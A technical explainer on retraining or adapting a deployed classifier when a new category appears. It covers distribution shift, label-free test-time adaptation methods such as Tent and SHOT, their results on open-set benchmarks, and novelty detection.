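# Retraining a Classifier When a New Category Appears: Annotating New Data or Adapting Without Labels

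## The choice an operator faces when a new category appears

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might identify the animal in a photograph or the family of malicious software that a suspicious file belongs to. Its developers train it on labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right answer, and then deploy it on unlabelled inputs. After deployment, the incoming data can move away from the training data, which engineers call distribution shift, or drift. Much drift changes only how familiar things look or how often they appear, but sometimes an input belongs to none of the classifier's categories. The operator can then adjust the classifier using the unlabelled inputs already coming in, or pay for labelled examples of the new category and train on those. The operator can also choose an option between these two, or do nothing.

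This happened in Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique, where ecologists use motion-triggered cameras known as camera traps. In *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on 41 categories from the park and then ran it on 623,333 new images. Those images included two species that were not among the 41 categories. African wild dogs, which conservationists had reintroduced, appeared in 24 images, and leopards, which had returned on their own, appeared in 5. The classifier flagged about 133,000 images with low-confidence predictions for people to check, including 20 of the wild dog images and 4 of the leopard images. It gave the other five a wrong label and did not flag them.

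### Why the list of outputs is fixed

A typical neural-network classifier ends in a layer with one output per class. With ten classes it computes ten scores, z₁ to z₁₀, and a function called softmax turns them into ten positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The classifier returns the class with the largest pᵢ. Developers fix the number of outputs before training, because training raises the correct class's score on each labelled example, and a class without examples can't be trained this way. The ten classes with outputs are the known classes. An input from an eleventh category still receives ten numbers that add up to 1, so the classifier assigns it to a known class. The largest number can also be high. Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026) warn in *FARM*, a study of malware classification, that softmax scores tend to stay high even for samples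 unlike anything in the training data.

Zhou (2022), in *Open-environment Machine Learning*, traces the design to an assumption that developers can list every label in advance. His counterexample is a system that uses sensors to monitor a forest for disease. An invasive insect, for instance, may bring in a disease that is new to the region. Developers can't prepare for this by inventing training examples of future classes, because nobody can foresee which class will appear, and Zhou judges a model that accommodates all of them impossible or prohibitively expensive.

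Other kinds of model have the same limit. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories used the pangolin tool to assign coronavirus genomes to lineages. Its core was a decision tree, a model that works like a flow chart. The tree could assign only lineages that experts had already designated by hand. O'Toole, Scher and colleagues (2021) report in *Assignment of epidemiological lineages in an emerging pandemic using the pangolin tool* that the team retrained the model every week to keep up.

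Vision-language models compare an image with a list of written labels, which the operator can edit without any training. But the list is finite, and somebody has to know what to add. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested six such classifiers on 50,000 photographs twice, once with all 1,000 labels available and once with each photograph's correct label removed. With a confidence threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct answers, roughly half of the predictions that passed were for photographs whose correct label had been removed. Most operators will see a lower proportion, since such photographs made up more than half of the pool, but the failure itself does not depend on the mix. Adding more labels to try to cover everything made the results worse.

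### How a new category differs from other drift

Here, x is an input, y is its correct label, and P is how often things occur. No method is reliable if there are no limits on how the current data can differ from the training data, so researchers group types of drift by what stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the standard cases.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the correct label for any given input does not, so P(y | x) stays constant. For example, a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be used to classify cartoons of them. In malware, developers rework a program from a known family to evade detectors, but it still belongs to that family.

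Under label shift, the class proportions P(y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, flu becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms do not change.

A change in the labeling rule is a change in P(y | x), which researchers call concept shift, concept drift or real drift. For example, when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, the same patient can receive a different label than before.

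A new category does not fit neatly into any of these three definitions. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) lists all three, then adds a further change that they do not explicitly include, which is the arrival of inputs from outside every known class. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, define the difference formally. The training data contain classes 1 to k, and class k + 1 has zero probability in those data but a positive probability in the current data. Their motivating example is a diagnostic system built before COVID-19.

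The usual correction for label shift weights each training example by its class's current share divided by its share in the training data. If flu has become twice as common, each flu example counts double. A new category's share in the training data is zero, so the correction would divide by zero, and there are no examples to weight anyway. *Dive into Deep Learning* accordingly limits the method to cases where the current data contain only categories already seen in training, and Garg and colleagues write that traditional techniques for label shift "break" on an unseen class.

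The terminology for new categories is inconsistent across papers. Guldemir and colleagues call the arrival of new malware families "label drift", which is easy to confuse with label shift. Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*, use "concept evolution", and *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) uses "semantic shift". Under a useful convention from Oliveira and colleagues, a class counts as novel until someone retrains the model and adds the class to its set of labels.

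Real deployments also mix several kinds of shift. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 camera traps, each at a fixed site, in intervals of about a month. Vegetation, light and weather changed the backgrounds (covariate shift) while the mix of animals changed (label shift). A species new to the site would arrive while both shifts were already happening.

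Kinds of shift differ in how visible they are without labels. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, injected artificial drift into about 590,000 payment transactions and monitored only signals that need no labels. These signals caught covariate shift every time but never caught a changed rule that left the inputs as they were, which they could not have detected even in principle. A new category usually falls between these two cases, because it is visible in the inputs to the extent that its members look different from the known classes. A drift alarm also doesn't show which kind of shift triggered it. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, found that common detectors based on a model's errors fire on covariate shift as well as on a changed rule, while a detector based on inputs alone missed every changed rule.

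### An invented example

Suppose a classifier has ten known classes, handles 10,000 items a week and labels 95% of them correctly. Then a new category appears and makes up 2% of the traffic. Total volume and accuracy on the known classes stay the same.

| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Items from known classes | 10,000 | 9,800 |
| of which correct | 9,500 | 9,310 |
| Items from the new category | 0 | 200 |
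| of which correct | 0 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 93.1% |
| Highest accuracy possible with the old list | 100% | 98% |

In general, if the new category's share of traffic is s, accuracy on the known classes is a, and recall on the new category (the share of its items that the classifier labels correctly) is r, then

overall accuracy = (1 − s) × a + s × r

With the old list, r is zero because the right answer is not among the possible outputs, so overall accuracy is 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%. Even a model that never confused two known classes would reach only 98%. Halving the error rate on the known classes would be an excellent result, but it would raise overall accuracy only to about 95.6% and leave all 200 new items wrong.

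A 1.9-point drop in accuracy is easy to overlook on a dashboard, and it understates the change. Weekly errors rise from 500 to 690, and 200 of those 690 come from the new category. Average recall across all eleven categories, weighted equally, is 86.4%. The classifier also becomes less precise on known classes, because it assigns the 200 new items to them. If the ten known classes are equal in size, their errors are spread evenly, and every new item resembles the same known class, the classifier assigns 1,180 items a week to that class. Only 931 of them belong there, so the share of correct assignments to that class falls from 95% to 79%.

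A new category can make up far less than two per cent of the images. Wild dogs and leopards together made up about 0.005% of the Gorongosa images, so even misclassifying all of them would not noticeably change overall accuracy.

### The options and what they cost

The operator of the invented classifier can do any of the following.

1. Leave the model alone and accept 93.1%.
2. Adapt without labels, changing the model or its outputs by means of unlabelled current data only.
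3. Flag and review, which means adding a novelty detector (a score and a threshold that pick out inputs unlikely to belong to any known class) and sending what it catches to a person.
4. Annotate some examples of the new category, that is, assign them their correct label, and make a light update that gives the existing model an eleventh output.
5. Retrain fully, training a replacement model on old and new examples together.

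Leaving the model alone is a reasonable option because an update can do harm. At 20 of the camera-trap sites, Jeon and colleagues took a general-purpose model of animal species and used the simplest method to train it further on all the labelled images collected so far at each site. The updated models averaged 53.2% accuracy on the next interval's images, compared with 75.8% for the original model. The main experiments assumed that the list of species was known beforehand, so the result applies to updating under ordinary drift and is only weak evidence about adding a class. Jeon and colleagues also tested simple rules for predicting whether an update would help at each interval, and the rules did about as well as random guessing.

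Adapting without labels normally keeps the ten outputs, so it stays under the 98% ceiling. One exception is the method of Garg and colleagues, who train a classifier with k + 1 outputs from labelled old data and unlabelled new data. They assume that the known classes still look the same and that some region of the inputs is free of the new category. The extra output means only "something new", and a person still has to find out what it is. Flagging similarly moves an item out of the wrong class, and the item gets its right label when somebody looks at it. Only a light update or full retraining gives the classifier itself a named eleventh class.

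Operators can combine the options, and researchers often design systems that do. *Classification under Streaming Emerging New Classes* (Mu, Ting and Zhou, 2016) divides the work into detecting new classes, classifying known ones and updating the model. The Gorongosa system flags images for people to annotate, then retrains. Guldemir and colleagues first make a light update from a few labelled samples, then retrain once enough have accumulated.

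The operator trades off money, delay and accuracy on the known classes. The money pays for annotators, reviewers and computing. Miao and colleagues estimate that one trained expert needs about 200 full working days to annotate a million wildlife images. At that pace, checking every item the invented classifier receives would take one expert two days a week.

In the example, every week before the new category has its own output adds 200 wrong labels, whether the time is spent waiting for true labels, annotating data or getting a new model approved.

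The third drawback is that training on new data can make a model worse at its old classes, an effect called forgetting. The formula above shows how little forgetting it takes to cancel the gain from an update. Suppose the updated model identifies all 200 new items. That adds 2 points to overall accuracy, but a fall on the known classes from 95% to just under 93% cancels it. If the model identifies only 80% of the new items, a fall of 1.6 points is enough. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they may not be. An operator who would rather mislabel ten familiar files than miss one sample of a new malware family can accept much more forgetting, but should accept almost none if the new category is harmless and unimportant.

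## How adaptation without labels works, and what new-category inputs do to it

Label-free adaptation has no labels to check the model's predictions against, so each method relies on an assumption instead. Most methods correct the class proportions, re-estimate normalisation statistics, minimise the entropy of predictions, or self-train on pseudo-labels. Researchers use the term test-time adaptation when the model is updated batch by batch on the same inputs it is classifying.

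None of the four methods can raise accuracy above the limit that a new category imposes, but they can still be worth using because a new category often appears while other drift is lowering accuracy on the known classes. However, the unlabelled data then include inputs from the new category, which violate the methods' assumptions.

### Correcting class proportions

Proportion correction leaves the model alone and adjusts its outputs. It is meant for label shift, where classes become more or less common but look the same as before. Write p_s for probabilities in the training data and p_t for probabilities in the current data. Bayes' rule then gives

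p_t(y | x) ∝ p_s(y | x) × p_t(y) / p_s(y)

The operator multiplies each class's score by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of a pneumonia classifier trained on data with a pneumonia rate of 0.1%. Suppose the true rate rises to 5%, and the classifier gives a patient a 2% chance of pneumonia. The correction multiplies the pneumonia score by 50 and the other score by about 0.95. After rescaling, the patient's chance of pneumonia is 52%.

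The operator doesn't know the current proportions, so Lipton and colleagues estimate them from the classifier's own predictions. Simply counting the predictions would be misleading, because the classifier makes mistakes. But the operator can measure those mistakes on labelled data from before the shift and put them in a confusion matrix, C, where Cᵢⱼ is the share of class j's inputs that the classifier assigns to class i. If each class still looks the same, these rates still hold, and

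share of predictions going to class i = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ × p_t(j)

With k classes, there are k equations to solve for k unknown proportions. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth under three conditions. The inputs within each class must look the same as before, every class in the current data must have appeared in training, and the matrix must be invertible, which fails if the classifier can't tell two classes apart at all. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes some refinements. One builds the matrix from the classifier's probabilities instead of its top choices, another penalises estimates far from the old proportions, and a third finds the proportions by maximum likelihood. They still divide all the traffic among the known classes.

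A new category violates the second condition. Suppose a classifier has two known classes, A and B, which are equally common, and it labels 90% of each correctly. Then a new category appears and makes up 20% of traffic, and the classifier labels all of it B.

| | Share of traffic | Predicted A | Predicted B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 40% | 36% | 4% |
| Class B | 40% | 4% | 36% |
| New category | 20% | 0% | 20% |
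| Total | 100% | 40% | 60% |

The estimator uses only the bottom row. It solves 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.6 for b, the share of B, and gets 62.5%, although A and B are still equally common. This mistake can't be detected from the predictions, because a real rise in B to 62.5% would also produce 60% B predictions.

The correction then makes the classifier worse on the known classes. It multiplies B's score by 1.25 and A's by 0.75, so an input needs an original A score above 62.5%, instead of 50%, to be labeled A. Inputs with A scores between 50% and 62.5% switch to B, although most of those from known classes belong to A if the original scores were accurate. The new items were already labeled B, so their labels don't change.

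The size of the error depends on how common the new category is and which classes it resembles. In the earlier ten-class example, where the new category makes up 2% of traffic and resembles one known class, the estimate for that class would rise from 10% to 11.9%. If the new items in the two-class example split evenly between A and B, the estimate would stay at 50%. This would do no harm, but the estimate couldn't be used to detect the new category.

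### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers. For each internal feature, such a layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

output = γ × (input − μ) / σ + β

A deployed model normally uses the μ and σ from its training data. If fog or a dirty lens changes the features, those values no longer centre and scale the features properly. The simplest form of test-time adaptation replaces μ and σ with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

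This works well on artificially damaged images. The standard test, CIFAR-10-C, applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur and fog, to small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each corruption has five levels of severity. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) measured an average error of 40.8% at the highest severity without adaptation. Replacing only the normalisation statistics reduced this to 17.3%.

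This adaptation assumes that μ and σ changed because the inputs' appearance changed, not their content. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the known classes, and a new category with mean 5 makes up 20% of the batch. The batch mean becomes 1 and the standard deviation about 2.2. A known-class input with a value of 1, which was one standard deviation above the old mean, now normalizes to 0. The differences between known inputs shrink to less than half their old size, although those inputs haven't changed.

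Matching the statistics also doesn't guarantee the right labels, even when every input belongs to a known class. *Beyond Domain Alignment* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves this with four classes whose features sit at the four points of a compass. If a corruption moves every input to the opposite point, the means, standard deviations and similarities between inputs stay the same, yet the classifier gets every input wrong. The example is extreme, but Bian and colleagues also found that updates made by DOCO, an existing method that matches statistics and similarities, could improve its own objective while moving individual images further from their correct class.

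### Minimising entropy

Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, goes a step further and trains part of the model. Its objective is the entropy of the predictions,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out and zero when the model puts everything on one class. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90/10 prediction has 0.33.

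For each batch, Tent first re-estimates the normalisation statistics and makes its predictions. It then calculates how the entropy of those predictions would change with each γ and β, and adjusts these parameters slightly to lower it. They make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. The adjusted model classifies the next batch. With a single prediction, the model could trivially lower the entropy by putting all the probability on its top class, so Tent optimises the whole batch together through parameters that all the inputs share.

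The reasoning is that confident predictions tend to be right, so making the model more confident should also make it more accurate. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates on corrupted images, and Tent reduced the CIFAR-10-C error from 17.3% with new statistics to 14.3%. But a model trained on handwritten digits was already wrong on 71.3% of photographs of house numbers, and Tent raised its error to 79.8%.

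New-category inputs are a worse case, because the model is wrong on all of them. Softmax has no output for "none of these", so adaptation can lower the entropy on such an input only by raising the score of a known class. Because all inputs share γ and β, this adjustment also changes how the model scores every other input. Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, describe how the model becomes overconfident on the unknown inputs and how the boundaries between its known classes shift.

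### Self-training on pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, used as if it were the true label. In basic self-training, the operator runs the model on current data, keeps the predictions above some confidence threshold, and trains the model on them. Wang and colleagues tested this as a baseline on CIFAR-10-C and got 15.7% error, between the error rates for new statistics and Tent.

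SHOT freezes the final layer and trains the rest of the network. It averages the features of each predicted class, gives each input the pseudo-label of the nearest average, and trains on these labels. It also rewards confident predictions and favours spreading predictions evenly across the classes, to keep the model from assigning every input to one class. T3A does no training. It replaces the final layer with a prototype for each class, which is an average of features, and updates the prototypes using current inputs that the model classifies confidently.

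All of these depend on the pseudo-labels being mostly right. A pseudo-label for a new-category item is always wrong, because it has to come from the old list of classes. If the new items resemble one known class, they enter that class's training examples or its prototype, and the class gradually expands to take in more of them. Errors can also build up without any new category. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), describes how early mistakes make later pseudo-labels noisier, while repeated updates erode what the model learned in its original training.

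Changes in class proportions can also harm adaptation. A model trained mostly on one class tends to predict that class when uncertain, and Park, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* that minimising entropy strengthens this bias. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested 13 adaptation methods on 560 pairs of training and current data. On image data, nearly all the methods, including Tent and updating the normalisation statistics, performed worse than the unadapted model when class proportions had changed severely.

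Garg, Erickson and colleagues repaired much of the damage by using pseudo-labels to balance the current data during training and applying proportion correction at the end. This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large changes. Both steps become less reliable when a new category is present, because balancing counts the new items as members of known classes and the correction can produce the kind of error in the two-class example above.

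### Testing known and unknown inputs together

In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) measured what happens when unknown inputs, those from outside the known classes, arrive during adaptation. They fed batches of 200 images to a classifier for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Half the images came from CIFAR-10-C and half from SVHN-C, a set of house-number photographs with the same corruptions. All the images were corrupted at the highest severity, and the researchers reset the model to its original state before each new corruption type.

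Besides Tent, they tested four methods that filter the inputs before learning from them:

- SAR drops inputs whose entropy is above a fixed threshold, then drops those that give unstable updates.
- SoTTA learns only from inputs whose top probability is high.
- OSTTA drops an input if the model's confidence in it falls after an update.
- UniEnt measures how similar each input is to the prototypes of the known classes and splits the batch into two clusters. It lowers the entropy of the cluster that looks known and raises the entropy of the other.

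The table gives accuracy on the known classes and two measures of how well the model's confidence separates known inputs from unknown ones. AUROC is the probability that a random unknown input gets a less confident prediction than a random known input, so 50% is no better than chance. The last column gives the share of unknown inputs that pass a confidence threshold set so that 95% of known inputs pass.

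| Method | Known-class accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | Unknown inputs let through (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.74 | 77.89 | 79.46 |
| Tent | 85.26 | 70.02 | 82.73 |
| SoTTA | 86.28 | 68.13 | 88.76 |
| OSTTA | 85.13 | 74.48 | 79.86 |
| SAR | 85.46 | 80.91 | 75.17 |
| UniEnt | 84.64 | 87.22 | 61.34 |

Tent gained 3.5 points of accuracy on the known classes but lost almost 8 points of AUROC, which means the model became worse at distinguishing new-category inputs from known ones. An operator who tracked only accuracy on the known classes would count this as a success. SoTTA had the highest accuracy and the worst separation between known and unknown inputs. Its filter favors inputs that the model classifies confidently, so it easily admits unknown inputs that the model confidently mislabels.

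UniEnt improved both measures, but it was still far from separating known and unknown inputs cleanly. Li and Shelhamer also chose the entropy threshold that gave the best average of known-class accuracy and correct rejections. With that threshold, UniEnt rejected 90% of the unknown inputs, but known-class accuracy fell from about 85% to 65% because it rejected many known inputs too. If 2% of 10,000 weekly items belonged to the new category, the same rates would catch about 180 of them and also reject about 1,900 items that the model had classified correctly. A sensible operator would choose a threshold that rejects fewer items and would therefore miss more of the new category.

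The methods' filters worked less well than their design might suggest. SAR's filter caught only 9% of the unknown inputs, so most could still influence the updates. OSTTA's caught 53%, SoTTA's 68% and UniEnt's 77%. The stricter filters also threw out many known inputs.

Li and Shelhamer changed the model's outputs instead of filtering its inputs. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid for each class, so that every score could be low at once, and retrained the final layer on the original training data. With these outputs, Tent reached 85.08% accuracy and an AUROC of 83.01%. Its accuracy was almost the same as ordinary Tent's, and its AUROC was 13 points higher. However, the change lowered accuracy in some of their other tests, and it can't be made without the original training data.

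Newer filters have brought modest gains. Hu and colleagues combine similarity to the prototypes with a separate measure of uncertainty, because a classifier can be uncertain about heavily corrupted known inputs and confident about some unknown ones. They report beating the strongest competing methods by 2.08 points on the CIFAR tests and 1.28 points on a larger test, using a score that combines correct classification of known inputs with rejection of unknown ones.

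### How much the share of unknown inputs matters

Most new categories start out as far less than half of a batch, and the damage to the known classes is then probably small. With no unknown inputs, Tent scored 87.93% on CIFAR-10-C. It scored 2.7 points less when half of each batch consisted of house numbers, and 0.7 points less when half came from CIFAR-100-C, whose photographs are more like those in CIFAR-10. Li and Shelhamer did not test unknown shares between zero and 25%, but if the loss is roughly proportional to the share, a new category at 2% of traffic would lower the score by about a tenth of a point.

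Filtering can hurt performance when there are no unknown inputs. UniEnt scored 83.84% on data without them, 4 points below Tent, and did slightly better when half the batch was unknown. This is probably because UniEnt splits every batch into two clusters, so when all the inputs are known, it treats some of them as unknown and trains the model to make less confident predictions on them.

At higher shares, the choice of method matters a lot. Li and Shelhamer ran a harder test on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs in 1,000 classes, and mixed in objects from other classes. This time they did not reset the model between corruption types. The figures are accuracy on the known classes.

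| Share of unknown inputs | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Tent | 9.6% | 7.2% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| SoTTA | 6.8% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| UniEnt | 37.3% | 36.7% | 35.5% | 32.4% |
| OSTTA | 40.6% | 40.1% | 38.3% | 35.0% |

Every method lost accuracy as the share grew, but UniEnt and OSTTA were still roughly twice as accurate as the unadapted model. None of the methods in the table detected the unknown inputs well. The unadapted model's AUROC was 43.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, and UniEnt's was between 47% and 54%.

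Tent fell below the unadapted model even with no unknown inputs. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) ran Tent on the same corruptions with the same type of network, but reset the model before each corruption, and it averaged 42.9%. Other differences in settings may explain part of the gap, but the gap suggests that letting updates accumulate over a long, changing stream can do much more harm than a new category does, and that an operator should keep a copy of the original model to restore.

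Li and Shelhamer also tested bursts of new items by placing one, two or three batches of only unknown inputs between the known ones. Most methods lost only a few points of accuracy as the bursts grew longer. But during the bursts, the model's confidence on the unknown inputs rose steadily, which would make them harder to flag later.

Stability also varied with the type of normalisation layer. As the unknown share rose from 25% to 75%, SAR with batch normalisation fell from 29.6% to 18.4%. On a vision transformer, which normalises each input separately, it stayed between 54% and 56%. The transformer is also a different and stronger network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the layer, but the pattern fits the mechanism, because separate normalisation prevents unknown inputs from distorting the statistics used for other inputs.

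### Results on the known classes

Label-free adaptation has its best record on corrupted images. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C separately. New normalisation statistics raised accuracy by 12.2 points on average, and Tent by 13.3. At the highest severity, Tent raised accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%. Tent's gain was much smaller in Li and Shelhamer's test, largely because training had already made their starting model resistant to corruption.

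Each method still did harm in six or seven of the 75 cases. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate and had little to gain. Guha Majumdar and Saha also tested EATA, a version of Tent that skips unreliable and repetitive inputs. On average, its accuracy differed by only 0.09 points from using new statistics alone. The filter apparently removed so many inputs that little entropy minimisation took place, so a cautious filter can make adaptation safe by preventing most of it.

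Results are more mixed under natural drift. Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation for Facial Expression Recognition under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, used three collections of face photographs that differ in source, the people shown and label quality. All three contain the same seven emotions, so there is no new category. The researchers trained models on one or two collections and adapted them to another with eight methods.

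SHOT produced the largest gain, raising accuracy from 41.8% to 53.2% when a model trained on the FERPlus collection was applied to AffectNet, whose labels are noisy. T3A raised accuracy by 7.5 points when a model trained on AffectNet was applied to FERPlus, the least similar pair. Tent improved accuracy in five of the nine transfers between collections, by up to 3.5 points, and lowered it in the other four.

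SHOT also caused the largest accuracy losses. It cut the FERPlus model's accuracy by 13.9 points on a third collection, RAF-DB. When Turnbull and colleagues used SHOT to adapt the RAF-DB model to more RAF-DB images, with no shift in the data, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 69.7%. They attribute the FERPlus model's loss to unreliable pseudo-labels. SHOT also pushes predictions to be spread evenly across categories, which may have contributed if some emotions were much more common than others.

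One suggestion is to choose a method by how similar the new data are to the old and how noisy the new data are. An operator can estimate similarity from unlabelled images, but judging noise is harder. Starting from the same model, one method gained 11 points in one transfer and lost 14 in another, and an operator without labels would have had little basis for predicting either result.

Brain recordings have given the least encouraging results. In *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*, Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026) tested Tent, SHOT and T3A on four large models pretrained on EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The tasks included detecting seizures and identifying sleep stages. Tent and SHOT often made the models worse, even on new patients from datasets the models had seen in pretraining.

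One test applied models pretrained on scalp recordings to recordings from inside the ear. Tent lowered balanced accuracy (average recall across the classes) by 0.1 to 6.4 points, depending on the model, and SHOT lowered it by 0 to 6.8 points. T3A raised it by 2.2 to 4.8 points for three of the four models and lowered it slightly for the fourth. T3A's largest gain in any test was 18.9 points, on a seizure dataset, but it also lowered accuracy on a task of telling normal recordings from abnormal ones. Larger batches did not reliably prevent these losses.

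Lee and colleagues suspect that T3A is more stable because it does not change the network's weights, but they did not test this. The methods they used were general-purpose, and one designed for EEG might do better. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), a study of a widely used vision-language model, likewise found that no method did best on every kind of shift. Methods that adjust normalisation layers did best on corruptions but were less competitive on natural shifts.

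A good result on corrupted photographs is weak evidence that an adaptation method will help with other kinds of drift. An operator who wants to use such a method needs at least a small labelled sample of current data to test it on, and may also notice the new category while collecting that sample.

### What the extra time costs

Adaptation also slows the classifier down. Most comparisons ignore this because they let each method finish before the next batch arrives. Sreeram and colleagues measured the delay on a desktop graphics card, where an unadapted network took 38.7 milliseconds to classify a batch of 64 images. Computing new normalisation statistics added about 2 milliseconds. Tent took 2.4 times as long as the study's baseline and SAR took 4.9 times as long, mostly because both methods have to calculate gradients after each prediction.

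They then simulated a stream that arrived about as fast as the unadapted model could handle it. If the model was still busy when a batch arrived, that batch was lost and counted as entirely wrong.

| | Batches handled | Accuracy on those batches | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New normalisation statistics | 97% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 41% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
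| SAR | 21% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

Tent more than doubled accuracy on the batches it handled, but it missed so many that the operator would have done better without it. This disadvantage disappears when there is enough time between batches. When batches arrived at a quarter of that speed, the methods ranked almost the same as in a test without time limits. A system that sorts camera-trap photographs overnight can use Tent, but one that has to keep up with live video may not be able to.

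On the much larger network that Turnbull and colleagues used for faces, T3A added about 2 milliseconds to a baseline of 125. Tent and the related methods took 183 to 587 milliseconds and needed more than twice the memory.

Freezing a model after a short period of adaptation can save computing, but it can also sharply reduce accuracy. Sreeram and colleagues allowed Tent one second of extra computing per corruption type, which was enough to adapt on the first 2.3% of batches. On the remaining batches, the frozen model's accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. It had switched to running averages of the normalisation statistics, which had not had time to settle. A variant of SHOT that kept the original training statistics maintained 32.2% accuracy after freezing. An operator who stops adaptation partway therefore needs to check which statistics the frozen model will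 use.

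## Detecting and grouping a new category from unlabelled data

The adaptation methods above use unlabelled data to improve predictions on the known classes. An operator can also search the same data for the new category by flagging inputs that look unfamiliar, estimating what share of the traffic is new, and sorting the new items into groups. These steps don't require labels, but they rely on assumptions about how the new category differs from the known classes, and unlabelled data alone often can't confirm those assumptions.

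### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

The novelty detectors that need the least computation score the classifier's confidence, for example by the highest softmax probability or the entropy of the prediction. A corrupted input from a known category can get a similar score to an input from an unknown one. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, plotted prediction entropy for corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and for images of house numbers, and found that the two sets of values overlapped.

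Distance scores use the features that the network computes just before its final layer. Lin and colleagues compare an input's features, z, with the prototype of each known class, c_j:

score = 1 − max_j (z · c_j) / (‖z‖ ‖c_j‖)

The score is 0 if z points in the same direction as some prototype and 1 if the closest prototype is at a right angle to it. This score separated known from unknown inputs more clearly. An operator who no longer has the training data can use the final layer's weights as prototypes, because in a well-trained network these weights align with the class averages.

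Setting the threshold doesn't require labels either. Lin and colleagues place it so that the scores within each side are as similar to one another as possible. If six inputs score 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.60, the threshold falls between 0.12 and 0.50. Like UniEnt's clustering, this rule will normally produce two groups even when every input belongs to a known category.

Another type of score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on the known classes tends to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. *Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (Li, Malialis and Polycarpou, 2026) presents SCIL, a system that sets a separate error threshold for each known class and flags an input if its error exceeds the threshold for the class the classifier predicted.

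Mu and colleagues designed SENCForest to distinguish odd members of known classes from members of a new class. It builds trees that divide the training data at random until few items remain together. Unusual items end up alone after only a few divisions, which identifies the sparse regions of the data. SENCForest draws a ball around the training items in each sparse region. If a later input lands in that region, the method treats it as an odd member of a known class when it falls inside the ball and as a member of a new class otherwise.

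Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the new category is rare. Suppose a detector flags 80% of items from the new category and 5% of items from known ones, and the classifier handles 10,000 items a week.

| New category's share of traffic | New items flagged | Known items flagged | Share of flagged items that are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
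| 0.2% | 16 | 499 | 3% |

The detector's AUROC is the same in all three rows because AUROC doesn't depend on how common the new category is. Researchers therefore often report AUPRC as well. AUPRC averages the last column over all thresholds, weighting each threshold by how many new items it adds. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the new category's share.

### Comparing old data with current data

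The operator also has a pile of current data that already contains the new category, and can train a second classifier to tell current items from old ones. Researchers call this a domain discriminator. Its training labels are free, since the operator knows which pile each item came from. With enough data and equal numbers of old and current items, its output approaches

probability of "current" = P_T(x) / (P_T(x) + P_old(x))

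where P_T is the distribution of current inputs and P_old that of the training data.

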